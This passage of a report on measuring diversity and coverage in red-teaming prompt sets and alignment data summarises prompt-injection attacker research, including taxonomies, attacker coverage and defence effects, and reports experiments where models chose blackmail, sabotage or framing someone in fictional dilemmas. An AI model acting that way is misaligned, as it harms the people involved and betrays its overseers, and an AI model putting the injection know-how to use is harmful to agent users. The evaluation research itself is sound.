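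In the section on formulas, average distance and effective rank placed the topic "time" at opposite ends, and the idea labels agreed with average distance. But the labels and average distance do not always agree. Rao's entropy was higher for the pooled answers about travel (0.351) than for those about hope (0.322), while the effective number of ideas, calculated from the labels, was lower for travel (2.95) than for hope (4.42).

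### Baselines for safety data

A set of safety prompts is more like a set of answers to one question than a sample of random text. Many are short requests for instructions, and those within a harm category also share a subject. Comparing their diversity with that of ordinary web text would therefore mostly measure the features that safety prompts have in common. The baselines below are proposals, because no standard ones exist for this kind of data.

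Pairs of prompts from different harm categories show how similar two prompts are when they share a register but not a subject. Pairs from the same category that ask for different things, such as a phishing email and a forged invoice, are a stricter test and closer to Schaeffer and colleagues' different-idea pairs. Known duplicates show how similar prompts are when only the wording differs. A developer can make these duplicates by having people reword a few hundred prompts without changing the request.

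A diversity score can look high or low depending on the reference points. Suppose the mean distance is 0.15 between known duplicates, 0.55 between prompts from different harm categories, and 0.90 between unrelated web texts. A red-teaming set with a mean pairwise distance of 0.45 is 75% of the way from duplicates to different harms, but only 40% of the way from duplicates to unrelated text. The second figure would make the set look repetitive because all its prompts are about harm.

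For the Vendi score and other scores that measure a whole set, the developer can draw several hundred random sets from a large pool of existing safety prompts and see where the candidate's score falls among theirs. The random sets should be the same size as the candidate, because size alone changes many scores. They should also have the same mix of harm categories, or a high score may only mean that the candidate covers more subjects.

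Human-written prompts are the natural baseline for an automated attacker. They should match the attacker's prompts in harm category, language and length, and the developer needs to know who wrote them. How many writers to include depends on how the attacker will be used. If it will replace a team of twenty testers, its prompts should be compared with the whole team's. If it will assist one tester, that tester's own prompts are a better baseline.

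### Thresholds for near-duplicates

As the first section described, Golchin and Wetter counted about 11% of AdvBench's 520 prompts as unique at a threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. Such percentages are very sensitive to the threshold. A prompt counts as unique only if none of the other 519 matches it, so even a tiny rate of chance matches can make most prompts look duplicated. If matches were spread randomly across all pairs, 11% of prompts would be unique when only 0.43% of pairs matched, and 94% would be unique when 0.012% matched.

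Baselines let a developer see both kinds of error before choosing a threshold. The figures below are invented, except for the last column, which is calculated from the second column assuming that chance matches are independent.

| Threshold | Different-harm pairs that pass | Known rewordings that pass | Distinct prompts wrongly marked, in a set of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.3% | 95% | 79% |
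| 0.90 | 0.01% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.001% | 25% | 0.5% |

A threshold of 0.80 catches nearly all the rewordings but would make a set with no duplicates look 79% duplicated. A threshold of 0.95 produces few false positives but misses three-quarters of the rewordings. If no threshold both catches most rewordings and keeps false positives low, the developer can use a low one to find candidate pairs and have people decide which are real duplicates.

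Measuring a rate of 0.01% takes many pairs, but a moderate number of prompts supplies them. With 110 prompts in each of 14 harm categories, there are about 1.1 million pairs from different categories, and 0.01% of these is 110 pairs. One person can read them all, which is worth doing because a few may be real duplicates with the wrong category label.

Real duplicates make a benchmark less precise than its size suggests. If a model fails on 10% of 520 independent prompts, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points. If the prompts instead form 52 groups of ten, and the model always passes or fails all ten prompts in a group together, the margin is about 8.2 points. A five-point difference between two models could then easily be chance, but a developer who counted all 520 prompts as separate tests would find it convincing.

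## Can a score show that a red-teaming set covers the ways a model can fail?

No score that depends only on the prompts can show that a red-teaming set covers the ways a model can fail. Coverage is the share of a defined space that the prompts reach, and that space includes cases nobody has found yet, whereas spread only describes the prompts a developer already has. The space could be a taxonomy of harms and attack styles, a reference set of other prompts, or the list of distinct failures found in testing, but each of these leaves something out.

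### An attacker whose spread fell as its success rose

Tava's experiment from the first section shows that spread and coverage can behave differently. In three runs, Tava rewarded an attacker model only for successful attacks on a defender model. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. By the last check, the average distance among attacks on the same request had fallen to 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 times the untrained attacker's figure. In two runs the ratio first rose, to 1.41 and 1.66, so at an early check, training would have appeared to make the attacker more varied.

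Meanwhile, the attacker got much better at causing failures. Before training, at least one of its eight attacks succeeded for 4 to 6 of the 26 requests, depending on the run. By the end, at least one succeeded for every request. If the stated space is this list of requests, the share with a known failure rose from about a fifth to 100% while spread fell by more than a third. Coverage may well have fallen if the stated space is instead the different ways of attacking each request, but a ratio of distances cannot measure by how much.

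The attacks also grew longer, from about 215 characters on average to between 258 and 431. Longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training, so Tava added a comparison that matches pairs of attacks by length. The ratios became 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and the upper ends of their 95% intervals rose to 0.84, 0.75 and 0.80. All three intervals are below 1, so length alone probably does not explain the narrowing. But Tava's rule required the intervals for the unmatched ratios to lie wholly below 0.75, and none of the matched intervals does. The matching is also rough, because the longest length band has no upper limit and contained at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs in two of the runs. However, the run whose attacks grew least had the lowest ratio.

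Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven strategy families. Two of the runs ended with the same spread ratio, 0.63, but at the last update one family accounted for 79% of successes in one run and only 32% in the other. A developer who saw only the ratios would judge the two attackers equally narrow. But the family labels are weak evidence. The embedding model used to measure spread also assigned the labels, by matching each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, and an attack that combined strategies still got only one label. Tava collected no human labels, so we don't know whether a reader would assign the attacks to the same families.

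### More subjects, the same styles

A diversity score can rise even when the mix of attack styles does not change. In an invented example, a developer has 120 prompts, 30 on each of four subjects. Within each subject, 80% of the prompts are plain requests, 10% use role play and 10% make a false claim of authority. The developer could replace prompts so that the set covers twelve subjects with the same mix of styles, or keep the four subjects and use the three styles equally often.

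Suppose any two prompts have a similarity of 0.1, plus 0.6 if they share a subject and 0.3 if they share a style.

| | Original set | Twelve subjects | Even styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| Prompts per style | 96, 12, 12 | 96, 12, 12 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.557 | 0.657 | 0.655 |
| Vendi score | 4.36 | 9.65 | 5.37 |
| Effective number of styles | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.00 |
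| Combinations of subject and style | 12 | 36 | 12 |

Adding subjects more than doubles the Vendi score, although the styles are exactly as lopsided as before. Mean pairwise distance hardly distinguishes the two changes. A count of filled cells can also mislead. On the 154-cell grid from Wang and colleagues' *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, the extra subjects would raise coverage from 12 cells to 36, but the set would still contain only 3 of the 11 styles. Coverage is therefore worth reporting for each axis separately, as well as for the cells.

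### Indices based on categories

The effective number of styles in the table is the exponential of the entropy of the style shares, so it requires labels but no embeddings. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) uses two similar indices to describe the failures its automated attacker finds. One is entropy divided by log K, where K is the number of categories. The other is the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two random items belong to different categories.

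These indices can show which kind of variety is missing. He et al. ran their attacker with four language models. The normalised entropy of the attack methods was about the same for all four, between 0.77 and 0.79. The entropy of the consequences, such as data theft or an unauthorised payment, ranged from 0.59 to 0.90, so one model's successes clustered on a few kinds of harm. A single score combining methods and consequences could have hidden that clustering.

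But the indices depend heavily on the list of categories. For the style shares of 80%, 10% and 10%, normalised entropy is 0.58 if the list has three styles and 0.27 if it has eleven. Splitting the plain requests into four equal groups, such as questions and commands, would raise the effective number of styles from 1.89 to 5.74 without changing any prompts. *ASPIRE* generates some of its attack methods for each system it tests, so its lists differ between systems.

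He and colleagues also recommend entropy because it is sensitive to rare categories. But like the Vendi score, it hardly changes when a rare category appears. If a set's prompts are spread equally over ten of eleven categories, its normalised entropy is 0.96. Adding the eleventh at a 1% share raises it only to 0.97. A list of the categories with no prompts would be more useful to a developer than either index.

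### How fine should a taxonomy be?

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports how many of six threat categories an attacker has triggered. With so few categories, very different attackers can all reach full coverage.

Research on prompt injection illustrates this. A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) presents PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts these attacks by how the text is written, regardless of its subject or goal. The same researchers built AutoPI, an automated attacker that works through the taxonomy. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares it with other attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agents. A category counts as covered if at least one successful attack belongs to it.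 The results below are for the model Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 6 | 31 | 78 | 42.9% |
| PIMiner | 6 | 22 | 48 | 65.4% |
| Climbing the Hill | 6 | 21 | 38 | 87.4% |

All three attackers cover 100% of the classes, but AutoPI covers 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques, so a coverage percentage means little unless the reader knows which level it measures. The attacker with the most successes reached the fewest techniques, and more than 99% of its successes used the same technique.

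A finer taxonomy still omits whatever its makers did not think of, and a list of single techniques does not cover combinations. Damianakis and Psounis found that a typical hand-made attack template combines three techniques. The 132 sub-techniques form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 sets of three, too many to test one by one in every scenario.

A covered cell may also contain very few prompts. If a model fails on 10% of the prompts that belong in a cell, one prompt has a 90% chance of missing the problem, and ten independent prompts have a 35% chance of all missing it. Kaur (2026) makes the same calculation for whole benchmarks in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a test with 520 independent prompts has a 59% chance of finding no failures. Making the prompts more diverse does not change these odds unless it also changes the failure rate.

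Effort within a category also matters for adaptive attackers. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind report in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. That fell to 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, which the general attacker evidently had not exhausted.

### Checking a coverage claim for circularity

AutoPI generates its attacks from PIAtlas's descriptions, and its successes are then counted using PIAtlas's categories, so its high coverage could be circular. Another attacker might be just as varied in ways that PIAtlas's categories don't cover.

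Among other checks, Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label every attacker's successful attacks three times from the text alone, without telling it which attacker wrote them. They counted a label if at least two of the three attempts agreed. Of the attacks that AutoPI wrote from the taxonomy and succeeded with on the first try at a scenario, 73% were labelled with the sub-technique AutoPI had aimed for, so the labels do not simply repeat AutoPI's instructions.

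They also compared the attackers at equal sample sizes, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to cover a technique. In random samples of 98 successes, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. AutoPI still came first, but its lead over PIMiner shrank from 9 techniques to 2.5.

The most informative check uses no taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis replaced each attack's goal, and details such as names and account numbers, with placeholders, so that the distance between two attacks reflects how they present their goals rather than what the goals are. They computed mean pairwise distance and the Vendi score with two embedding models. With the first model, AutoPI and PIMiner both had a Vendi score of 9.7, and AutoPI's mean distance was slightly higher (0.47 against 0.45). With the second, PIMiner scored higher on both measures, with a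 Vendi score of 13.9 against at most 11.8 for AutoPI.

The second embedding model is the more independent check, because the first was instructed to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. The *SoK* paper had already shown that such an instruction helps an embedding model recover PIAtlas's categories. With the instruction, that model's clusters agreed with the taxonomy about halfway between chance and a perfect match, clearly more than without it. This is encouraging for anyone who wants embeddings that reflect attack style, but it also means that the first model partly groups texts by the same differences as the taxonomy.

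AutoPI leads with both embedding models on the scenarios that the benchmark's own fixed attack does not solve. It is fair to look at these scenarios separately, because AutoPI tries the fixed attack first and stops if it works, so 98 of its roughly 400 successes share one template. But a developer who received AutoPI's output would get those 98 attacks as well. The checks support the claim that AutoPI reaches more of PIAtlas's techniques, but only partly support the broader claim that its attacks are more varied. Damianakis and Psounis have not run AutoPI with another taxonomy.

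Technique counts are also higher for attackers that combine many techniques in one text. On a second, smaller benchmark, eight successes from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average, compared with 8.8 for AutoPI, because each PIMiner attack had about five technique labels and each AutoPI attack had fewer than two. By embedding distance, AutoPI was the more diverse, at 0.61 compared with 0.57 for PIMiner.

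Subtraction can also remove the effect of subject matter on the distance between prompts. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the embedding of a starting prompt from the embedding of the successful attack that came from it, then measures the distances between these differences. Another of its measures subtracts the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt instead. The paper's measures sometimes rank methods differently. One version of its attacker was less diverse than the baseline by word overlap (0.51 against 0.61) but slightly more diverse by the measure that subtracts the nearest unsuccessful prompt (0.96 against 0.92).

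The nearest-unsuccessful measure could produce such a rise even if the attacks were no more varied. This version of the attacker succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 11% for the baseline, so it left fewer unsuccessful prompts. The nearest unsuccessful prompt would then tend to be further away, which makes the differences longer and increases the distances between them.

### Reference sets

A developer without a taxonomy can compare a red-teaming set with a reference set of other prompts. Recall, a measure from research on image generators, is the share of reference items that lie close to at least one item in the evaluated set. "Close" usually means within the distance from the evaluated item to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set. An isolated item has distant neighbours, so it can seem to cover a large region. A later measure, called coverage, avoids this by using the distance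 from each reference item to its neighbours in the reference set instead.

In *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, Wang and colleagues instead use optimal transport, the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving its mass. They define

fidelity = exp(−N/κ)

diversity = exp(−(W − N)/κ)

where N is the average distance from an evaluated item to its nearest reference item, W is the average distance that mass moves in the cheapest plan, and κ is the average distance between two random reference items. Fidelity is high if every evaluated item resembles something in the reference set. Diversity is high if the evaluated items are also spread over the reference set in the right proportions.

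Suppose a reference set contains four equally common kinds of attack, with a distance of 1 between kinds and 0 within a kind. Then κ is 0.75, and four possible evaluated sets score as follows.

| Evaluated set | Kinds reached | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| One kind only | 1 of 4 | 0.37 |
| Two kinds, half each | 2 of 4 | 0.51 |
| Four kinds, at 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% | 4 of 4 | 0.45 |
| Four kinds, a quarter each | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

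The lopsided set contains every kind of attack, yet it scores lower than the set with only two. This is reasonable for training data, where proportions matter. For a red-teaming set, a developer may care more about whether each kind appears at all, which recall measures more directly. The optimal-transport score also drops only slightly when a rare kind is missing. If the reference set had ten equally common kinds and an eleventh at 1%, a set with only the ten common kinds would still have a diversity of 0.99.

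Wang and colleagues tested their measures on academic papers and Wikipedia articles. In all ten collections they built, diversity rose by 0.013 to 0.025 per added topic, while fidelity mostly showed no clear trend. This is good evidence that the diversity measure detects missing topics, but little evidence that it detects missing attack styles, which may affect the embeddings much less.

Comparison with a reference set also cannot reveal a gap that both sets share, and new discoveries do not raise the scores. If a tenth of a perfectly matched set in the four-kind example were replaced with a new kind of attack, at a distance of 1 from all the others, diversity would stay at 1 and fidelity would fall to 0.88, as if the new attacks were a defect.

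Finding a suitable reference set is difficult. Kaur compared the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real chatbot queries. With MiniLM embeddings, the average similarity was 0.19 within the benchmarks but only 0.055 between the benchmarks and the queries. So the benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use, but they might still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of rare failures, had a similar problem. It got only about 200 distinct behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public dataset, and even after expanding these to about 2,000 with variants, it judged the set too limited to represent a real deployment.

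### Counting distinct failures

The third option is to count the distinct failures that testing produces. *ASPIRE* treats two failures as distinct if they differ in consequence, attack method or the place where the attack text appears, so repeating the same failure does not raise the count.

He and colleagues tested one version of their attacker that only explored new combinations and another that only exploited promising ones. The exploiting version succeeded in more tests (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct failures (24 against 81). The full attacker, which did both, succeeded in 52.4% of tests and found 96 distinct failures.

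The same distinction matters for judging defences. A defence called MELON lowered the full attacker's success rate on AgentDojo only from 52.4% to 51.0%, but Damianakis and Psounis point out that it removed 18.8% of the distinct failures. Another defence, PI-Guard, lowered the success rate more, to 42.0%, but removed only 12.5% of the distinct failures.

However, a count of failures depends on the model as well as the attacks. When Damianakis and Psounis tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust model, each attacker succeeded in only four to six of up to 97 scenarios, and none covered more than 9 of the 34 techniques. A developer who saw only the coverage figure could not tell whether the model was robust or the attacker had tried only a narrow range of attacks. Recording which categories the attacker tried, as well as which ones worked, helps to distinguish these cases.

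The count also covers only what the search found. *CART* (2026), which describes another adaptive attacker, warns that its results are not estimates of failure rates in real deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that red-teaming may miss important classes of risk, and that the risks testers find can depend on who they are and what instructions they get.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

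Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a forest survey missed. Their estimates rely on rare species, because a survey that finds many species only once has probably missed others. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which analyzes false statements by language models, defines the Good-Turing estimator as the share of items in a sample whose kind appears exactly once. This share estimates the probability that the next item will be of a new kind.

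Suppose a developer sorts 500 successful attacks into kinds of failure, and 15 kinds appear once and 6 appear twice. The estimated chance that the next success shows a new kind is 15/500, or 3%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. A formula that the statistician Anne Chao published in 1984 estimates the minimum number of unseen kinds. It divides the square of the number of kinds seen once by double the number seen twice, which gives 225/12, or about 19. Many kinds of failure can therefore remain undiscovered even when the next success is unlikely to show a new one.

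*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a related estimator to predict how many more theorems a language model would produce with further questioning. The estimator combines the numbers of items seen once, twice and so on up to k times, and the choice of k limits the size of the estimate. With k = 3, the estimated number of unseen items cannot exceed about 20 times the number already seen. Long-range estimates of this kind therefore depend partly on the researcher's settings.

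These methods assume independent draws from one unchanging source, which is a more serious problem for red-teaming because an attacker that learns from earlier attempts violates that assumption. Kaur argues that a hundred prompts amount to one trial if each builds on the last. Even with independent draws, the estimate applies only to the source that produced them. *Estimating the Number of Stable Configurations for the Generalized Thomson Problem* (2015), which estimates how many stable arrangements of charges a computer search has missed, explicitly assumes that a similar search method would find the arrangements with similar probabilities.

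The AutoPI results show that this assumption can fail badly for attacks. Climbing the Hill's 788 labelled successes covered 21 techniques. At most 21 techniques could have appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next success would contain a new technique is at most 21/788, or 2.7%. Yet each of the other 13 techniques worked against the same model for at least one other attacker. The low estimate would reasonably predict what Climbing the Hill would do next, but it would be a poor guide to the model's remaining weaknesses.

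Comparing the results of two different attackers gives better evidence. Ecologists estimate the size of a population by multiplying the counts from two surveys and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. AutoPI's full search found 31 techniques, three other attackers together found 28, and 25 techniques appeared in both sets. The estimated total is 31 × 28/25, or about 35, close to the 34 in the taxonomy. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both tend to find the same easy techniques, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Two attackers built on similar language models may well do this, so a developer should pair an automated attacker with human testers, or at least with an attacker that searches very differently.

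## Does alignment data that scores as more diverse produce better-aligned models?

In two large experiments, one on following instructions and one on reasoning, training sets with higher diversity scores tended to produce more capable models. The link to alignment is much less certain. In the most informative alignment experiment discussed below, the gains were attributed mainly to better-reasoned responses and unfamiliar training situations, and a diversity score could easily miss both.

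### Prediction as a test of a score

A developer who chooses training data mostly wants a better model, so a natural test of a diversity score is whether it predicts the result of training. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han et al., 2025) states as a rule that if two datasets have comparable size and quality, the same base model should perform better after training on the one with the higher score. The test is attractive because it doesn't require an agreed definition of diversity.

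The weakness of correlational evidence is that a diversity score and model performance can share a cause. Larger datasets usually have higher Vendi scores and also produce better models. Data quality and difficulty can also affect both. Suppose quality has a correlation of 0.8 with a diversity score and 0.9 with performance, and diversity itself has no effect. The score would still have a correlation of about 0.72 with performance.

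A small experiment on DCScore shows how much the source of the data can matter. Zhu and colleagues had a language model generate training data for text classifiers at three temperatures. As the temperature rose, DCScore rose from 482 to 2,082 and the classifiers' accuracy from 89.1% to 90.4%. When the generator saw a few examples first, its most varied set had a nearly equal DCScore of 2,048, but accuracy was 73.4%, 17 points lower. The rise within each group is weak evidence, because three points fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

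### NovelSum and instruction tuning

Instruction tuning trains a model on requests paired with good responses. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) built 53 sets of 10,000 examples, fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on each, and tested the models on two benchmarks graded by GPT-4. Most of the varied sets came from a pool of about 396,000 conversations. The selection methods included random choice, even sampling from clusters, and repeatedly picking the example farthest from those already chosen. They made the low-diversity sets by duplicating between 1 and 5,000 distinct examples until each set had 10,000.

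They also proposed a new score, NovelSum, which adds up how much each text differs from the others:

novelty of text i = Σⱼ (1/rankᵢⱼ) × √σⱼ × dᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between texts i and j. The rank is 1 for the nearest neighbour of text i, 2 for the next nearest, and so on. The density factor σⱼ is 1 divided by the total distance from text j to its ten nearest neighbours in the whole pool.

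The ranks give nearby texts more weight, which fixes a problem with mean pairwise distance. That score is almost the same for sets A and B from the section on formulas, even though A has only two distinct prompts and B has a hundred. Without the density factor, the average novelty is 0.70 in set A and 2.59 in set B. Set A scores lower because the 49 nearest neighbours of every text are copies at distance 0, and these get the largest weights.

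The density factor increases distances in crowded parts of the pool. If a text's neighbours are four times closer than usual, distances to it are doubled. Yang and colleagues include the factor because a score based only on distance would undervalue requests about mathematics or code, which lie close together in embedding space but can still teach a model different things.

NovelSum predicted model performance best, with a correlation of 0.97 across 53 sets used to train LLaMA and 0.90 across 25 sets used to train Qwen-2.5-7B. Each figure is the average of a value-based and a rank-based correlation. But 24 of the LLaMA sets consist of copied examples, and some of these produced much worse models. Models trained on copies of 100 distinct examples scored −1.35 on the paper's combined performance scale, compared with 1.05 to 1.32 for models trained on sets selected from the pool by five methods.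 A diversity metric can therefore get a high correlation largely by detecting heavy duplication, which a developer could find without embeddings.

Choosing among those five selection methods is closer to a developer's usual problem. The table compares the reported correlations over all sets with rank correlations calculated from the five methods' average results.

| Score | LLaMA, all sets | LLaMA, five methods | Qwen, all sets | Qwen, five methods |
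|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Vendi score, order 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.76 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.7 |

These correlations are very uncertain because they are based on only five points. The Vendi score is nearly useless on LLaMA but the best of the three metrics on Qwen. NovelSum is the only metric that does reasonably well on both, which is encouraging but far weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.97 would normally provide.

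Some of the Vendi figures also look wrong. One text copied 10,000 times has a reported score of 10,800 but should score 1. Yang and colleagues apparently did not divide the similarity matrix by the number of texts. That omission would multiply every score by 10,000 but leave the correlations unchanged. Another oddity, which could affect the correlations, is that on Qwen a random sample from the pool has a lower Vendi score than an equally large sample from any of the pool's three sources. Mixing sources should normally raise the score.

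NovelSum's correlation with model performance also depends on its settings. On LLaMA, squaring the rank weights lowers the correlation to 0.81, and using σ instead of √σ lowers it to 0.76, about the same as for mean pairwise distance. If the settings were chosen on LLaMA, the Qwen result is better evidence that the metric works.

A stronger test is to select data for a high score and see whether the model improves. Yang and colleagues built a set by repeatedly adding the text with the highest novelty. Models trained on it averaged 6.47 on one benchmark and 78.07 on the other over three runs, compared with 6.33 and 75.46 for models trained on data sampled evenly from clusters. This supports using embeddings to select instruction data. It doesn't show that NovelSum is the right score, though, because the set also had the highest Vendi score and mean pairwise distance of all the LLaMA sets.

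### Measuring diversity with gradients

Embeddings describe what a text is like, while a gradient describes what a model would learn from it. The gradient of an example is the list of small parameter changes that would most quickly alter the model's error, or loss, on that example. If a model takes one small training step on example z, its improvement on another example z′ is roughly proportional to

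gradient of z · gradient of z′

When two examples' gradients point the same way, training on one also helps with the other, so the second adds little. Jung and colleagues' score, G-Vendi, is the Vendi score computed on gradients instead of embeddings. They use a small existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, to compute a gradient for each problem and its solution. They then rescale each gradient to length 1 and compress it to 1,024 numbers by random projection, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients.

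The gradient comes from predicting the solution, given the problem. A question about a bakery and one about a football team may have distant embeddings, but if both need the same equation, their gradients can be similar. This may explain why gradient diversity predicts reasoning performance better than embedding diversity does.

To test the score, Jung and colleagues used a language model to generate 1.5 million examples for each of two tasks, mathematics and natural language inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another). They drew 300 subsets with varying diversity at several fixed sizes, trained a model on each, and tested the models on seven unfamiliar benchmarks per task. The table shows rank correlations between each score and average performance.

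| Score | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of skills labelled by a language model | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

If scores and performance follow a joint normal distribution, choosing the set with the higher embedding Vendi score would pick the better of two random mathematics sets about 78% of the time, and choosing by G-Vendi would do so about 86% of the time. Embeddings are clearly useful for mathematics data, but a 7-billion-parameter embedding model did hardly better than counting word pairs.

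The last row of the table also shows a possible confounder. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, so its average over a set doesn't measure whether the texts differ from one another. Yet it correlates fairly strongly with performance on both tasks, in opposite directions. The subsets evidently differed in more than diversity, even though they had the same size and came from the same generator. Differences in difficulty could explain part of the other scores' correlations as well.

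In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues compared two kinds of diversity in generated mathematics problems. They generated one collection from 10,000 example problems and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of people that guide the generator. They generated the other from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas, so it had more varied topics and phrasing but fewer kinds of reasoning. Training on 10,000 examples from the first collection gave a score of 54.8 on the unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 38.2 for the second.

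G-Vendi ranked the two collections correctly, at 63.2 and 51.9, while the embedding Vendi score ranked them in the wrong order, at 22.0 and 24.5. With 50,000 examples, the embedding scores were 30.8 and 31.2, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, but the gap in performance grew to 21 points. The experiment doesn't isolate reasoning style precisely, because a hundred example problems may omit whole areas of mathematics. It does show that an embedding score can rise when a training set gets much worse.

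Gradients also depend on the model used to compute them. On sets of 10,000 mathematics problems, G-Vendi's correlation with performance was 0.90 with the original small model and 0.91 with a small Llama model, but it fell to 0.77 with a version of the original that had not been trained to follow instructions. A developer who uses gradients therefore still has to report and test the model that produces them.

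Jung and colleagues also used gradients to generate data. Their method groups existing examples by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall in the smaller groups. Performance kept rising as this method added examples, but levelled off at about 50,000 to 100,000 examples with plain generation or with personas. Because the method changes the data directly, this is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlations are.

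Diversity mattered less on test problems similar to the training examples. On those problems, dataset size had more influence, and raising diversity above a fairly low G-Vendi score did not reliably help. This matters for alignment because a developer may see improvement on a familiar test and wrongly expect it in new situations.

### What changed behaviour in alignment training

Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment directly tests how models behave in new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers compared several kinds of fine-tuning data for Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful option in 22% of cases before this training.

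| Extra training data | Approximate tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of similar dilemmas with better reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data, in which a person faces an ethical problem and asks the model for help, looked much less like the test, in which the model itself has to act. Training on dilemmas similar to the test lowered the harmful choices but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour in an older version of those audits.

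Kutasov and colleagues compare these datasets by content and size but not by any embedding-based diversity score, so we can't tell from their results whether the advice data would have scored higher. It might have, because the researchers wrote scenarios for many parts of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. But it might have scored lower, because every example is a conversation in which someone asks for advice.

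The training set's distance from the test is separate from the spread within it. For example, a set of nearly identical advice conversations would be far from the test but have little spread. A developer who chose examples similar to the test dilemmas would have rejected the advice data, and one who chose only for spread would have had no particular reason to include it.

The quality of the responses had a large effect of its own. In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. The rate of harmful choices was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. The rewriting would not change a diversity score computed on the prompts, and it could even lower a score computed on the responses, because answers that reason from the same principles may be more alike.

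Another experiment by Kutasov and colleagues did vary the breadth of training. The original reinforcement learning tasks covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with little or no context. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts (a developer's background instructions to the model). The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Mixing in these tasks produced a small but significant increase in how quickly the model improved on the dilemmas.

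A diversity score computed only on the users' requests would not reflect this change. A score computed on the whole input might, but that would depend on the embedding model's input limit and on how much long tool descriptions affect the embedding. It is also unclear whether breadth was the cause. The test dilemmas involve tools, so adding tool descriptions made the training data more like the test as well as more varied.

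Earlier training can change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a Model Spec, a description of how a model should behave, before the usual alignment fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned on the same data could then learn different values if their earlier documents were about different specs, even though any score of the fine-tuning data would be the same for both.

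### Similarity between alignment data and later training

Companies often fine-tune an aligned model for their own tasks, and this later training also affects the model's safety. Hsiung and colleagues (2026) found in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety weakened more when the fine-tuning data was more similar to the original alignment data. A diversity score for the alignment data alone cannot measure that similarity.

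The average cosine similarity between two sets is the dot product of their average embeddings. If each set's average embedding has length 0.7, each set has a mean pairwise distance of about 0.51, by the identity in the section on formulas. But the average similarity between the sets could be 0.49 if their averages point the same way, or 0 if they are at right angles. Two alignment sets with equal diversity could therefore differ greatly in how exposed they are to a particular later task.

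This finding does not justify making alignment data as unusual as possible, because developers often don't know what a customer will train on, and data chosen to differ from one task may resemble another. When the later training data is known, comparing it with each candidate alignment set would be more informative than comparing the candidates' diversity scores.

### From capability to safety

The experiments on instruction and reasoning data give developers good reason to avoid repetitive training data, and that advice probably applies to alignment too. The correlations in those experiments are a much less reliable guide to how well a particular diversity score will work on safety data. NovelSum was tested on general helpfulness and G-Vendi on tasks with definite answers, and both sets of results average performance over many questions. A safety developer may care more about a rare but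 serious failure, which hardly affects an average.

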